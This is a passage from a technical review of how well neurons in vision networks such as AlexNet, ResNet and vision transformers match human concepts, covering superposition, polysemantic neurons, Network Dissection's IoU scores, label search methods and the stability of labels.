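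Several newer studies look for overlapping features using adversarial examples, which are images with small changes designed to make a network answer wrongly. If features overlap, a small change can activate many of them slightly, and their effects on one answer can add up. According to Shi and colleagues, Stevinson and others (2026) confirmed this in networks with known features. When those networks had as many dimensions as features, the features' directions became perpendicular and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. In vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the attacks followed the overlaps more closely as the researchers narrowed the last layer. But the "features" in that experiment were the ten output classes, so it doesn't show what hidden neurons store.

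Results for hidden layers are less consistent. Gorton and Lewis (2025) found that sparse autoencoders reconstructed a ResNet-18's activations more accurately when the network was more robust to attacks, which would fit reduced superposition. Bereska and others (2025) estimated the number of features from how evenly activity spreads over a sparse autoencoder's features. They found that training a network to resist attacks could raise or lower this number, depending on how hard the task was for a network of that size.

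*Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models* (2025) used an activation function called SoLU, in which large values suppress smaller ones, to limit interference between features in small image classifiers. ConvNeXt and some related designs were hardly affected, while MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3 depended on interference. This suggests that how much features share neurons varies with the architecture. The evidence is indirect because suppressing small values could harm a network that uses them for something other than superposition.

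In a 2026 paper that Shi and colleagues review, Kong and others split neurons into more neurons with fewer connections each, without adding connections overall. In networks trained on logical tasks, polysemanticity fell and accuracy rose, as expected if crowding features into shared neurons had been the problem. Accuracy also rose in convolutional networks. Random splits worked nearly as well as planned ones, so the benefit doesn't depend on identifying which features shared a neuron.

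### Which observations separate the causes

Inspecting a neuron's top images is a poor way to choose between these explanations. Bolukbasi and others (2021), cited by Shi and colleagues, found that the top examples for random directions formed coherent patterns about as often as those for trained neurons. Listing labels for different activation ranges is also a poor way to choose, because the list doesn't show how many features the layer has or the angles between them.

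Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, found directions in a ResNet-50 that were easier to interpret than its neurons, and considered this consistent with superposition. But features that are rotated relative to the neurons would produce the same result, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that methods for finding learned directions can recover interpretable features without superposition.

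The spatial explanation is the easiest to test. Researchers can label the original cells instead of the enlarged map to remove the values that interpolation created. They can then measure the neuron's activations on images of skies without windmills. If the neuron stays near zero, the middle activations depended on the windmill. If it reaches the middle range, the sky itself activates it.

Looking at what feeds into a neuron can help tell whether it responds to one theme or several features. *PURE* (2024) takes the images that activate a neuron most and traces which neurons in an earlier layer contributed to the activation in each. It then groups the images by these contributions and treats each group as a separate "virtual" neuron. This split a neuron that responded to hairy dogs and mazes into one virtual neuron for each. If dogs and mazes had activated the original neuron through the same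 curly lines, the contributions for both should have looked alike.

K-means always returns the requested number of groups, and the method assumes that each meaning has its own circuit. Two groups are therefore convincing only if they are clearly further apart than groups from a neuron with one known function. The method also starts from the images that activate the neuron most strongly. Comparing the contributions for a neuron's peak activations with those for its mid-range activations would test more directly whether the two have different causes. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) likewise replaces a mixed channel with several channels that each respond to one concept, which is hard if the concepts activate the channel in the same way.

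Even clear evidence that a neuron responds to several features would not show whether the cause is superposition, rotation or chance. A rotation can give every feature its own neuron if the features' directions are perpendicular, but not if there are more features than neurons. Nobody has the reliable count of features needed to apply that test to a real vision model. Retraining the network from different random weights would change accidental pairings, but it could change superposed ones too. In Stevinson's networks with known features, attacks designed for one network worked on another only 5% of the time when nothing in the data favoured a particular arrangement of features, and up to 98% of the time when correlations in the data did. Making the layer wider should reduce both accidental and superposed pairings. Shi and colleagues conclude that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes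 to polysemantic neurons in a trained model.

Neuron 368 in ResNet-18 responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks at different strengths. Shared surroundings are an unlikely explanation, because closets and windmills rarely appear in the same photograph. A shared pattern of slats or spokes could still explain the responses. If tracing the neuron's inputs ruled that out, it would need separate labels for its activation ranges, whether the features came together through crowding, rotation or chance.

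## How many neurons can be matched to a human concept?

Published estimates of the share of neurons that match a human concept range from none to about three quarters. The studies use different networks, but their definitions of a match vary much more, and estimates for AlexNet alone span nearly the whole range.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) made the earliest of these counts in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*. They asked online workers to name what the images that most strongly activated a neuron had in common. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, tested the same type of network but looked for neurons that respond to one kind of object and little else. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, used CLIP-Dissect to label neurons in four vision transformers.

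| Study | Network and layer | What counts as a match | Share of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, 2014 | AlexNet, each layer | A worker's label fits more than 75% of the top 60 images | about 60% |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2017 | AlexNet trained on scenes, five convolutional layers | Raters accept a person's phrase for the top patches | 49–76% |
| Bau and colleagues, 2020 | VGG-16 trained on scenes, last convolutional layer | IoU with a single concept is at least 0.04 | at least 18% |
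| Gale and colleagues, 2020 | AlexNet trained on objects, last convolutional layer | At least 80% of people see a common object in generated images | 4.3% |
| Gale and colleagues, 2020 | AlexNet trained on objects, last three hidden layers | Every image of one class activates the neuron more than any other image does | 0% |
| Mu and Andreas, 2020 | ResNet-18 trained on scenes, last convolutional layer | The formula for the top 0.5% of activations has a common meaning | 69% |
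| Goh and colleagues, 2021 | CLIP, last convolutional layer | The researchers judge the neuron interpretable | 76% |
| La Rosa and colleagues, 2023 | ResNet-18 trained on scenes, last convolutional layer | Labels are related in all five activation ranges | about 15% |
| Dorszewski and colleagues, 2025 | Four vision transformers, all twelve blocks | The label's score is above the layer's mean | 40–43% |

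### A phrase that fits the strongest images

In the 2014 study, each worker saw the parts of 60 images that most activated a neuron and wrote down any visual theme they shared, such as "car", "blue" or "vertical lines". The worker then marked the images that didn't fit. For about 60% of the neurons in each layer, more than three quarters of the images fitted. Many of the neurons above this threshold matched a theme other than an object. In the last pooling layer of the scene-trained network, 115 of the 256 neurons did not detect objects.

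The human evaluation of Network Dissection reused phrases that people had written for this project. For each neuron, the researchers kept the most common of three phrases or, if the writers disagreed, the most confident writer's phrase. In the results that Zhou and colleagues published in 2017, a neuron counts as "interpretable" if new raters accepted this phrase for its top patches, regardless of IoU or the concepts in Broden.

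| Convolutional layer | Interpretable neurons | Share | Of these, object neurons | Share with an accepted automatic label (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 59% | 2 | 22% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 49% | 22 | 28% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 64% | 109 | 35% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 67% | 127 | 40% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 76% | 114 | 54% |

The last column is the share of neurons that are interpretable times the share of those neurons' Network Dissection labels that raters accepted. It may be slightly too low, because raters didn't judge the automatic labels of the other neurons.

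People could therefore name a majority of the neurons in four of the five layers, while labels from a fixed list of concepts worked for a majority only in the last layer. The gap is widest in the first layer, where nearly all the interpretable neurons respond to colours or textures. Raters accepted 44% of the automatic colour labels there and 26% of the automatic texture labels. People did better with their own phrases, but they also found textures hard, and other raters accepted only 68% of their texture phrases.

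Even the 76% in the last layer includes some neurons that other studies would call polysemantic. Raters judged whether a phrase described most of the 15 patches, so "cats" would be a valid description if eight patches showed cats and seven showed cars. The 2014 rule had a higher threshold, requiring more than three quarters of the images to fit.

### Counting concepts instead of neurons

The main results of Network Dissection are counts of how many different concepts have at least one matching neuron in a layer, not shares of neurons. Bau and colleagues called this count the number of unique detectors and used it to compare networks. Ten neurons that all match "airplane" add only one to the count, so it is a minimum for the number of neurons that match a concept. The true number could be several times higher.

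Bau and colleagues (2020) found matches for 51 object classes, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on scenes. That makes 93 concepts for 512 neurons, so at least 18% of the neurons had a match. They also examined a network that generates pictures of kitchens. In the layer with the most matches, they listed 19 object units, 41 part units, one material unit and six colour units, again out of 512. That is 13% of the neurons, or at least 13% if the counts refer to distinct concepts rather than neurons.

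*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), a critique of this line of work, argues that only a small fraction of neurons have an IoU above 0.04, even in ResNet, the network with the most unique detectors. It adds that only about a quarter of the concepts match any neuron. But the number of matched concepts can't show that the fraction of matched neurons is small, because several neurons often match the same concept. A quarter of Broden's 1,197 concepts is about 300, which would account for about 15% of the 2,048 neurons in ResNet-152's last convolutional layer if each concept matched one neuron, and more if some matched several.

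In the smaller ResNet-18, roughly 55% of the neurons score above an IoU of 0.04 if the scores follow a log-normal distribution (a bell curve with its right side stretched out). This estimate uses the mean of 0.05 and standard deviation of 0.03 that La Rosa and colleagues give for single-concept labels. With the slightly higher mean of 0.059 that Mu and Andreas found, the same calculation gives about 72%.

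In these estimates, the share of neurons that count as matched also depends heavily on the cut-off. With a mean IoU of 0.05, about 74% of the neurons would pass a cut-off of 0.03, about 39% would pass 0.05, and about 6% would pass 0.10. The usual cut-off lies where the scores are densest, so a difference of one percentage point in IoU can change whether most neurons count as matched.

Counting unique detectors is more useful for comparing networks, which is why Bau and colleagues designed the measure. ResNet had the most, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained on scenes had more than networks trained on single objects, probably because recognising a kitchen requires recognising the things in it. Zhou and colleagues also tested networks that learned from unlabelled images, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles or predicting the sound that goes with a video frame.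 These had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. A network trained to add colour to grey pictures had almost no colour detectors, presumably because it never received colour as input.

A more accurate network doesn't always have more matches. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values during training, raised AlexNet's accuracy on scenes from 50.0% to 50.5% but significantly reduced the number of unique detectors. Retraining the same network from different random weights made little difference to the count.

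Dividing the number of matched concepts by the number of neurons would put wide layers at a disadvantage. When the researchers tripled the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer to 768 neurons, its neurons matched more concepts. Widening it further to 1,024 and 2,048 neurons added few new ones. The ratio then falls even if every added neuron matches a concept that another neuron already matched. VGG had the highest ratio of unique detectors to neurons, although ResNet had more unique detectors.

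A network can also represent a concept without having a neuron for it. CLIP recognises many public figures, but Goh and colleagues found that the vast majority have no neuron of their own and are represented by a combination of neurons. The Trump neuron, for example, contributes to recognising Mike Pence. A network can therefore represent most of the concepts it is tested on even if few of them can be matched to a single neuron.

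### Neurons with several meanings

Mu and Andreas manually inspected a random sample of 128 neurons in ResNet-18, along with formulas of up to ten concepts describing their strongest activations. They judged that 88 (69%) had learned some meaningful combination of concepts. The other 40 (31%) were polysemantic.

A stricter judge might reject some of the 88 meaningful neurons. For 50 of them, the words in the formula were clearly related, as with different kinds of towers. Another 10 responded to a narrower version of one concept, such as water that isn't blue. The words in the other 28 formulas seemed unrelated, but the neurons' images shared a visible feature, such as the vertical rails of cradles, buses and fire escapes. Someone who read only the formulas would accept 60 of the 128 neurons, or 47%, so matched neurons are a majority only because the researchers also looked at the images.

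Goh and colleagues examined 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer of CLIP's image network, using the photographs that most activated each neuron, synthetic images that activated it strongly, and the written English words it responded to most. They judged 76% of the neurons interpretable and 18% polysemantic but with interpretable parts, and could not interpret the other 6%. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 64% to 88% for the interpretable neurons and about 7% to 29% for the polysemantic ones.

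These results agree surprisingly well. The interval for Mu and Andreas's 69% runs from about 61% to 77%, so sampling error alone could explain the difference from CLIP. The figure for AlexNet's last convolutional layer is also 76%. People who looked at a neuron's strongest responses could therefore make sense of roughly 70–75% of the neurons in three quite different networks.

Only three of the 50 CLIP neurons responded to nothing the researchers could name. Nine others responded to more than one nameable thing. If this pattern is typical, when a neuron has no good single label, it is usually because it responds to several recognisable things.

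The share of matched neurons drops steeply when every activation range has to fit one theme. La Rosa and colleagues put it at about 15% after checking 128 neurons by hand, a check they call subjective. It is also unclear how they treated default labels, which covered 93% of the lowest ranges in this network. If the two samples were similar, at most 7% of neurons could have had specific labels in all five ranges, so the researchers must have ignored some default labels or counted them as related to the others to reach 15%. If they had ignored all the default labels and compared only the specific ones, the share might have been higher. The 15% figure is good evidence that few neurons respond to one theme at every activation strength, but it is not a precise estimate.

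### Object detectors and false alarms

Even if the images that activate a neuron most strongly all show butterflies, the neuron may fail to respond to most butterflies and may respond to many other things. Gale and colleagues tested for this in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. They recorded the activations of 5,210 neurons in the last three hidden layers on 721,536 images that the network had classified correctly.

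Of the 60 images that activated one neuron most strongly, 59 showed a monarch butterfly. The neuron easily met the standard of the earlier work on object detectors, which required more than 75%. But the dataset contained 1,241 images of monarchs, so those 59 were only 5% of them. Images of monarchs appeared at every activation strength, and 72 of them didn't activate the neuron at all.

To find the best threshold for each neuron, Gale and colleagues used a measure called informedness:

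informedness = share of the class above the threshold + share of other images below it − 1

A perfect detector scores 1, and a neuron whose activation is unrelated to the class scores 0. Although the monarch neuron scored 0.82, more than 99% of the images above its best threshold showed something other than a monarch. The lowest such share for any neuron was 96%.

A neuron can have false-alarm figures this high and still be informative about a class, because any single class is so rare. Suppose a neuron responded to 95% of monarchs and 5% of other images. It would fire on about 1,180 monarchs and 36,000 other images, so 97% of its responses would be false alarms. It would still carry a lot of information about monarchs, and the network could combine it with other neurons to rule out the remaining images. But calling it a monarch detector would mislead anyone who wanted to know what a typical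 activation means.

Gale and colleagues admit that what counts as a "detector" is partly a matter of terminology. They suggest that a neuron might count as one if, at some threshold, it responded to most images of a class and most of its responses were to that class. For monarchs, this would mean firing on at least 621 of the 1,241 images and on fewer than 0.1% of all others. The neurons they tested were far from meeting this standard, and the best one ranked only 8% of its class above every image from other classes.

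Other measures made the same neurons look much more selective. One compares a neuron's mean activation on its preferred class, μ_A, with its mean on everything else, μ_other:

selectivity = (μ_A − μ_other) / (μ_A + μ_other)

In the layer just before the output, 1,487 of 2,239 neurons (66%) scored above 0.9 on the selectivity measure. Only 14 of the 2,239 (0.6%) had one class filling more than 90% of their top 60 images, and none passed the strictest test, in which every image in the class has to activate the neuron more than any image outside the class. Selectivity can be high because many neurons are at or near zero on most images. If a neuron's activation is 38 on 5 of a class's 100 images and zero on the other 95, its mean for the class is 1.9. With a mean of 0.1 on all other images, it still scores 0.9.

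Gale and colleagues also looked at the neurons with the highest IoU for "bus" in VGG-16 and two versions of GoogLeNet. On average, buses activated these neurons more than other things did. But for each neuron, fewer than 75% of the 60 ImageNet images that activated it most were of buses, and for one GoogLeNet neuron, none were.

In the last test, volunteers saw 100 generated images that strongly activated a neuron and said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. A shared colour, shape or texture did not count. At least 80% of the volunteers said yes for 4.3% of neurons in the last convolutional layer and 3.1% in the next layer.

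The test is probably too hard. Each output neuron is trained to respond to one class, so all of them should pass, but only 59.3% did. If the test missed object neurons in the last convolutional layer at the same rate, their true share there would be about 7%. That is still far below the 45% of neurons that raters had accepted as object neurons in the scene-trained AlexNet. Training on scenes produces more object detectors, which may explain some of the difference. The earlier raters also saw highlighted patches of real photographs, which are easier to recognise than generated images.

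### A cut-off that decides the answer

A count by Dorszewski and colleagues seems to show directly that fewer than half of the neurons in vision transformers have a reliable label. They analysed four models with the same architecture but different training: one trained on labelled images, two trained on images alone (DINOv2 and MAE), and CLIP. Each model has twelve blocks, and they labelled one layer of 768 neurons in each block. On average, between 309 and 331 of the 768 neurons counted as labelled.

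CLIP-Dissect gives every neuron a label and a score for how well that label fits. Dorszewski and colleagues kept only the neurons that scored above their layer's mean, so the number kept doesn't show how well the labels fit overall. For example, if a layer's five neurons score 0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 0.20 and 0.24, the mean is 0.16 and two neurons pass. The same two would pass if all five labels fitted twice as well, or if every score were ten times lower and none of the labels meant anything.

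In a symmetric distribution, half of the scores are above the mean. If a few scores are very high, they pull the mean up and fewer than half exceed it. The 40–43% of scores above the mean in all four transformers therefore describes the shape of the distribution and does not show how many neurons match a concept. The same analysis of ResNet-50 found similar shares in most layers.

The researchers chose the rule so that each layer would contribute a similar number of labels, which suits their purpose of comparing the kinds of concepts in different layers. Early layers had fewer than 100 different labels, and late layers had about twice as many. In the first layer of the model trained on labelled images, 19 neurons were labelled "green". Colours dominated the first layers but were almost absent from the last, where objects, animals and plants were common.

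A user study by CLIP-Dissect's creators, which Dorszewski and colleagues cite, is a better guide to how often the method's labels work. In the study, 55–80% of the descriptions fitted, and about 20–30% of neurons had no simple label. People who inspected neurons in AlexNet, ResNet-18 and CLIP found similar results.

The share of neurons matched to a concept can also depend on which neurons researchers choose to label. FALCON, a method from Kalibhat and others (2023), describes a neuron by matching crops of the images that activate it most strongly to captions. It labels only neurons that first pass its criteria for being "explainable". *CoSy (2024)*, a comparison of labelling methods, notes that this restriction rules out the random sample of neurons needed for a fair comparison. A high success rate among preselected neurons is weak evidence of the rate across the whole layer.

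### Newer ways to find mixed neurons

Some recent work ranks neurons by how mixed their responses are instead of sorting them into matched and unmatched. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, take the 50 image patches that activate a neuron most and divide them into two to five clusters. Their polysemanticity index is high if the clusters are well separated, correspond to different image classes, and each fit one description clearly better than any other.

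In ResNet-50, neurons in the last stage scored much higher on the index than those in the stage before. This can be reconciled with the AlexNet results, where the last layer had the largest share of interpretable neurons, because the index gives higher scores to neurons whose clusters are easy to name. A late neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts has two clear themes, while an early one may respond to a mixture of textures that nobody can describe.

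The index can also be high for a neuron with a single theme. If a neuron responds to dogs, its clusters may correspond to different breeds, which are different classes in ImageNet. Late layers are closer to the network's final answer, so their clusters would tend to follow the classes anyway. One of the three controls for chance also doesn't work as intended, because it rotates the patches' numerical descriptions at random. Rotation leaves the distances between them unchanged, so this control can't show how well random patches would cluster.

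*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) splits mixed neurons into several new ones whose values add up to the original neuron's value. Like *PURE*, it groups a neuron's strongest activations by what fed into them. In an example from DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels, the images that activate one neuron most strongly include several unrelated subjects.

Their clustering method finds the number of groups from the data, so it is better suited to counting than methods that need the number in advance. A count of neurons with more than one group would still depend on how many of the strongest activations the researchers included. It would also include as mixed any neuron that detected the same concept in two different ways.

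It is well established that transformers have mixed neurons, but the 2025 shares can't show how common they are. The counts in this section that are based on human inspection come from convolutional networks, the newest of which is from 2021.

### When matched neurons are a minority

A clear majority of neurons in a network's last convolutional layer can be matched to a human concept if only the strongest activations have to fit, people can describe the concept in their own words, and any visual property counts. Changing just one of these conditions can lower the share sharply. In AlexNet, it falls from 76% to about 54% if the words must come from Network Dissection's list, and to 45% if only objects count. In ResNet-18, it falls from 69% to about 15% if the weaker activations must also fit.

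Almost no neurons match a concept if each must respond to most images of one object class and to little else. That is a demanding standard for a hidden neuron, because later layers combine its output with hundreds of others. But many people would take "butterfly detector" to mean a neuron that meets this standard, so failing it matters for how researchers name neurons, even if it doesn't impair the network.

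These shares count every neuron equally. Bau and colleagues removed neurons from VGG-16 to measure their importance, and found that neurons among the four most important for many scene classes tended to match concepts better than those important for one class or none. The neurons without a good match may therefore account for less of the network's performance than their number suggests.

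## How much of the mismatch comes from the way it is measured?

In ResNet-18, the best single concept for a neuron's strongest activations has an average IoU of only about 0.06. This suggests that most neurons match human concepts badly, although the score itself, the list of concepts, the search for formulas and the choice of images can all distort the result.

### The score has a ceiling

Two masks of different sizes can never reach an IoU of 1. Their intersection is at most as large as the smaller mask, and their union is at least as large as the larger one, so for a neuron mask N and a concept mask C

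IoU = |N ∩ C| / |N ∪ C| ≤ min(|N|, |C|) / max(|N|, |C|)

In Network Dissection, a neuron's mask covers 0.5% of all pixels. If a concept covers 5% of them, the score cannot exceed 0.005/0.05, or 0.1, even if every pixel in the mask shows the concept. A concept that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels cannot reach the usual cut-off of 0.04.

A neuron can therefore have a low score even when it is strongly associated with a concept. If the concept covers 5% of the pixels, an IoU of 0.05 means that 52% of the neuron's mask overlaps the concept, about ten times as much as expected by chance.

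The ceiling also affects which label a neuron gets. Suppose a neuron's mask covers 0.5% of the pixels and lies entirely on buildings, which cover 10%. The IoU for "building" is then 0.05. If doors also cover 0.5% of the pixels and a tenth of the mask lies on them, the IoU for "door" is 0.0005/0.0095, or 0.053. The neuron is labeled "door", even though 90% of its strongest activations lie outside doors.

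La Rosa and Gilpin labelled neurons in a ResNet-50 that classifies bird species. One set of labels came from a segmentation model limited to broad categories such as "bird". These labels covered 67% of the pixels in the neurons' highest activation range, but their average IoU was only 0.029 because birds also covered many pixels outside that range. Labels for species, colours and body parts covered only 19% of the range but had a higher average IoU of 0.077.

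The ceiling helps explain why broad labels lose, but it doesn't explain most of the low scores. For the scene-trained ResNet-18, the winning formulas covered 18% of the pixels in the highest range, and that range covered 14% of the formulas' pixels. These averages imply that a typical neuron mask was about three quarters the size of its label's mask, which puts the ceiling near 0.75, but the actual score was 0.070.

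The coarse activation map also reduces the measured overlap. In the last layer of ResNet-18, cells are 32 pixels apart. Suppose a neuron's mask has the right size and shape but is half a cell too low and half a cell too far to the right. The IoU then drops to 0.39 for an object 64 pixels wide and high, and to 0.14 for one 32 pixels wide and high. Coarse maps could therefore account for much of the mismatch for small objects, but less for large ones.

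IoU is still one of the better scores for choosing between labels. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores by corrupting the annotations of correct concepts and checking whether the score fell. In the first test they removed half of a concept's annotations at random, and in the second they added false ones until there were twice as many. IoU fell for 94% of neurons in the first test and almost all in the second, and only four other scores passed both. Recall, which measures how many of a neuron's top images fit the label, never fell when they added false annotations.

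The team also measured how consistently each score ranked correct labels above wrong ones, using neurons with a known function, such as those in a network's final layer. IoU reached 0.81 and correlation 0.88, where 1 is perfect. The team suggests that turning activations into "on" and "off" loses useful information, and that no single threshold suits every neuron. Some neurons may therefore get the wrong label even when the right one is on the list.

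### Why longer formulas score higher

Allowing longer formulas always raises the best IoU or leaves it unchanged, so a higher score doesn't have to mean a better explanation. In their work on optimal formulas, La Rosa and Gilpin rewrite the score in a way that makes this easy to see. If a formula has I pixels inside the neuron's mask and E pixels outside it, then

IoU = I / (|N| + E)

Adding another concept with OR brings in *i* new pixels inside the mask and *e* new pixels outside it. The score rises whenever *i*/*e* is greater than the current IoU. At an IoU of 0.05, a concept can therefore improve the formula's score even if 95% of the new pixels it adds are outside the mask.

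For the large masks of a neuron's weakest activations, even unrelated concepts pass this test, as with the default labels found in untrained networks.

La Rosa and Gilpin point out that the best possible IoU would approach 1 if formulas could be any length. The higher scores that Mu and Andreas got from longer formulas therefore come partly from real improvements and partly from additions that explain little.

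### Changing the annotator and the vocabulary

Mu and Andreas suggest three reasons why their formulas leave so much of a neuron's behaviour unexplained: noise in the activations, mistakes by the neuron, and concepts missing from the annotations. Adding the missing concepts by hand takes a lot of work, because someone has to outline each one in every image.

La Rosa and Gilpin's open-vocabulary method, published in November 2025, avoids this work. The user writes a list of concepts, and a segmentation model that accepts text assigns each pixel to the best-fitting concept on the list. Separate lists can cover objects, parts and colours, so one pixel can have several labels. The method then searches for formulas of up to three concepts in each activation range, as before. If a label looks wrong, the user can add concepts to the list and repeat the search.

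On Ade20K, the new method raised the average IoU in the highest range only from 0.070 to 0.079. With four other segmentation models, the result was between 0.064 and 0.082. La Rosa and Gilpin gave the model the same 150 concepts that the human annotators had used, so this comparison tested the effect of changing the annotations, not the effect of a larger vocabulary. The small difference shows that errors in the human annotations are not the main reason for the low scores.

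Their results on other datasets are more informative about vocabulary. These scores are all for the highest activation range of the same ResNet-18, with 512 neurons in the first row and 50 randomly chosen neurons in each other row.

| Probing dataset | IoU with human annotations | IoU with the open-vocabulary method |
|---|---|---|
| Ade20K, 150 concepts | 0.070 | 0.079 |
| Ade20K, 847 concepts | 0.098 | 0.103 |
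| PASCAL-Context, 459 concepts | 0.077 | 0.079 |
| COCO-Stuff | 0.078 | 0.080 |
| PASCAL VOC | 0.077 | 0.051 |
| Mapillary Vistas (street scenes) | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | 0.050 | 0.045 |

In the highest activation range, the human-annotated score rose by 0.028 with 847 concepts instead of 150, about two and a half times the sampling error. In the four lower ranges, it changed by no more than 0.001. This makes sense if a neuron's strongest activations respond to specific things that a short list leaves out.

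Even so, the longer list explained little more of what activates the neurons. The new labels were more specific, as the share of their pixels that fell in the highest range rose from 14% to 24%. But they covered only 20% of the pixels in that range, up from 18%.

The scores also depend on the pictures used to test the network. Street scenes gave the lowest scores, presumably because a network trained on all kinds of scenes has many neurons for things that don't appear in a street. Using pictures unlike the network's training data can also make scores too high. When La Rosa and Gilpin probed the bird network with Ade20K, one of the best-matched concepts was "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, although the bird dataset has no pool tables. The neuron may respond to pool tables, but that reveals little about what it does with birds.

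To estimate how often the list of concepts caused the mismatch, the two researchers examined the labels on which human annotations and the segmentation model disagreed. In the highest range, they attributed disagreements affecting 12% of the concepts to differences in level of detail, such as "mountain" and "hill". Another 36% seemed to reflect gaps in the list. In some of these cases, the two methods produced different labels and pictures, but all the pictures shared a visual pattern that wasn't on the list.

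One neuron seemed to respond to shop windows, but Ade20K doesn't annotate them, so the neuron's label included "trade name" instead. When La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing concepts to the list, the search used them and the IoU rose from 0.093. Adding a concept doesn't guarantee that the search will select it, so this is good evidence that the old list was too short.

Even an open-vocabulary model doesn't give every concept a fair test. Memory limits how many concepts the model can handle at once. It must also label every pixel, so if the right concept is missing, it may apply a wrong one. This may be why the method did badly on PASCAL VOC, which annotates only 20 kinds of object. Most of these models also learned from phrases like "a photo of a cat", which suit objects better than patterns. They might still fail to detect the vertical rails that explained one of Mu and Andreas's neurons.

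La Rosa and Gilpin also asked 100 people to judge labels for the highest range. Participants saw the parts of images that activated a neuron and rated, from 1 (none) to 5 (all), how many concepts in its label appeared there, had the right level of detail, and were useful for the network's task.

| Network and source of labels | Appears in the images | Right level of detail | Useful for the task |
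|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes, human annotations | 3.53 | 2.98 | 3.13 |
| Scenes, open vocabulary | 3.53 | 3.19 | 3.34 |
| Birds, human annotations of Ade20K | 3.17 | 3.08 | 1.51 |
| Birds, broad categories | 3.83 | 3.22 | 2.59 |
| Birds, open vocabulary | 3.32 | 3.27 | 4.30 |

For scenes, human annotations and the open-vocabulary method did not differ by a statistically significant amount. For birds, the task-specific vocabulary made the labels much more useful, but people thought broad labels such as "bird" appeared more consistently in the images. They also found it hard to give "bird" a low score when the active region showed only a head or a wing. Each method labeled a different set of neurons, so some of the differences may come from the neurons themselves.

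The ratings also show that a low IoU doesn't always mean a label looks wrong. Labels with an average IoU below 0.08 scored 3.53 out of 5 for appearing in the images, though this standard was easy to meet because a concept counted even if it appeared in only some of them.

### Searching every formula

La Rosa and Gilpin's optimal search, first published in 2025 and revised in May 2026, always finds the best formula, which beam search can miss. It calculates exactly how AND, OR and NOT change the overlap for pixels with one annotation, and the highest and lowest possible overlap for pixels with several.

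Every unfinished formula gets a best and a worst possible score. The algorithm extends the most promising formula first and discards any formula whose best possible score is lower than another's worst possible score. When no candidates are left, the highest-scoring formula found is guaranteed to be the best of the permitted length and form.

On Broden, where many annotations overlap, the search took about 96 minutes per neuron in ResNet-18, roughly as long as ordinary beam search. La Rosa and Gilpin estimate that checking every formula would take about 400 million hours.

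The comparison with beam search uses the top 0.5% of activations. The IoU columns include only the neurons for which the two searches gave different answers.

| Network | Beam-search labels that were not optimal | IoU from beam search | Best possible IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

Averaged over all the neurons in a layer, the gain is less than 0.001 in each network. A neuron just below the 0.04 cut-off might now pass, but a better search would hardly change the overall results.

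The choice of search method can change what a label means. For one neuron, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms. The dataset has no evidence for this, because none of its images show a ball pit in a dining room. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same IoU but excludes dining rooms only for flowers.

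### Labels that change with the images

The images in a probing dataset are a sample, and a different sample might give a neuron a different label. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) used CLIP-Dissect to label neurons in a ResNet-50 with 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 images. One neuron's label was "merchandising", "slogan" or "signage" depending on the number of images, and another's was "python", "sculpture" or "reptiles". In the examples they show, labels based on more images described the neurons more accurately.

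They also derived a limit on how far a measured IoU is likely to be from its true value. With probability 1 − δ, the error for a given concept is at most

√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

where *n* is the number of images that activate the neuron, show the concept, or both. In a dataset of 50,000 images, suppose the top 0.5% activate the neuron and 50 others show the concept. Then *n* is 300, and with 95% probability the error is at most 0.078. This is a worst-case limit. If the true IoU is 0.05, ordinary sampling error would be about 0.025 in either direction, which is still enough to move a neuron across the 0.04 cut-off.

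Scores based on pixels use many more data points, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to show the same thing, so the number of images still matters.

To find out how stable a label is, Yan and colleagues use the bootstrap. They draw images at random from the probing dataset, allowing repeats, until they have a new dataset of the same size. They do this 100 times and label the neuron each time. They then report a set of labels, adding the most frequent ones first until the set accounts for at least 95 of the 100 runs. For CLIP-Dissect, this added only about 30% to the running time, because the network has to process each image just once.

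| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection: share of runs with the most frequent label | 79% | 91% | 28% |
| CLIP-Dissect: share of runs with the most frequent label | 67% | 51% | 54% |
| Network Dissection: labels needed to cover 90% of runs | 2.1 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| CLIP-Dissect: labels needed to cover 90% of runs | 3.1 | 5.9 | 5.6 |

In ConvNeXt, Network Dissection's most frequent label appears in barely a quarter of the bootstrap runs, so the label from any one run is unreliable. A label can also be stable but wrong. For example, a neuron that responds to vertical rails might be labeled "fire escape" in every run if the list has no closer concept. The bootstrap also draws from the same collection of images each time, so it can't measure how the label would change with a different collection.

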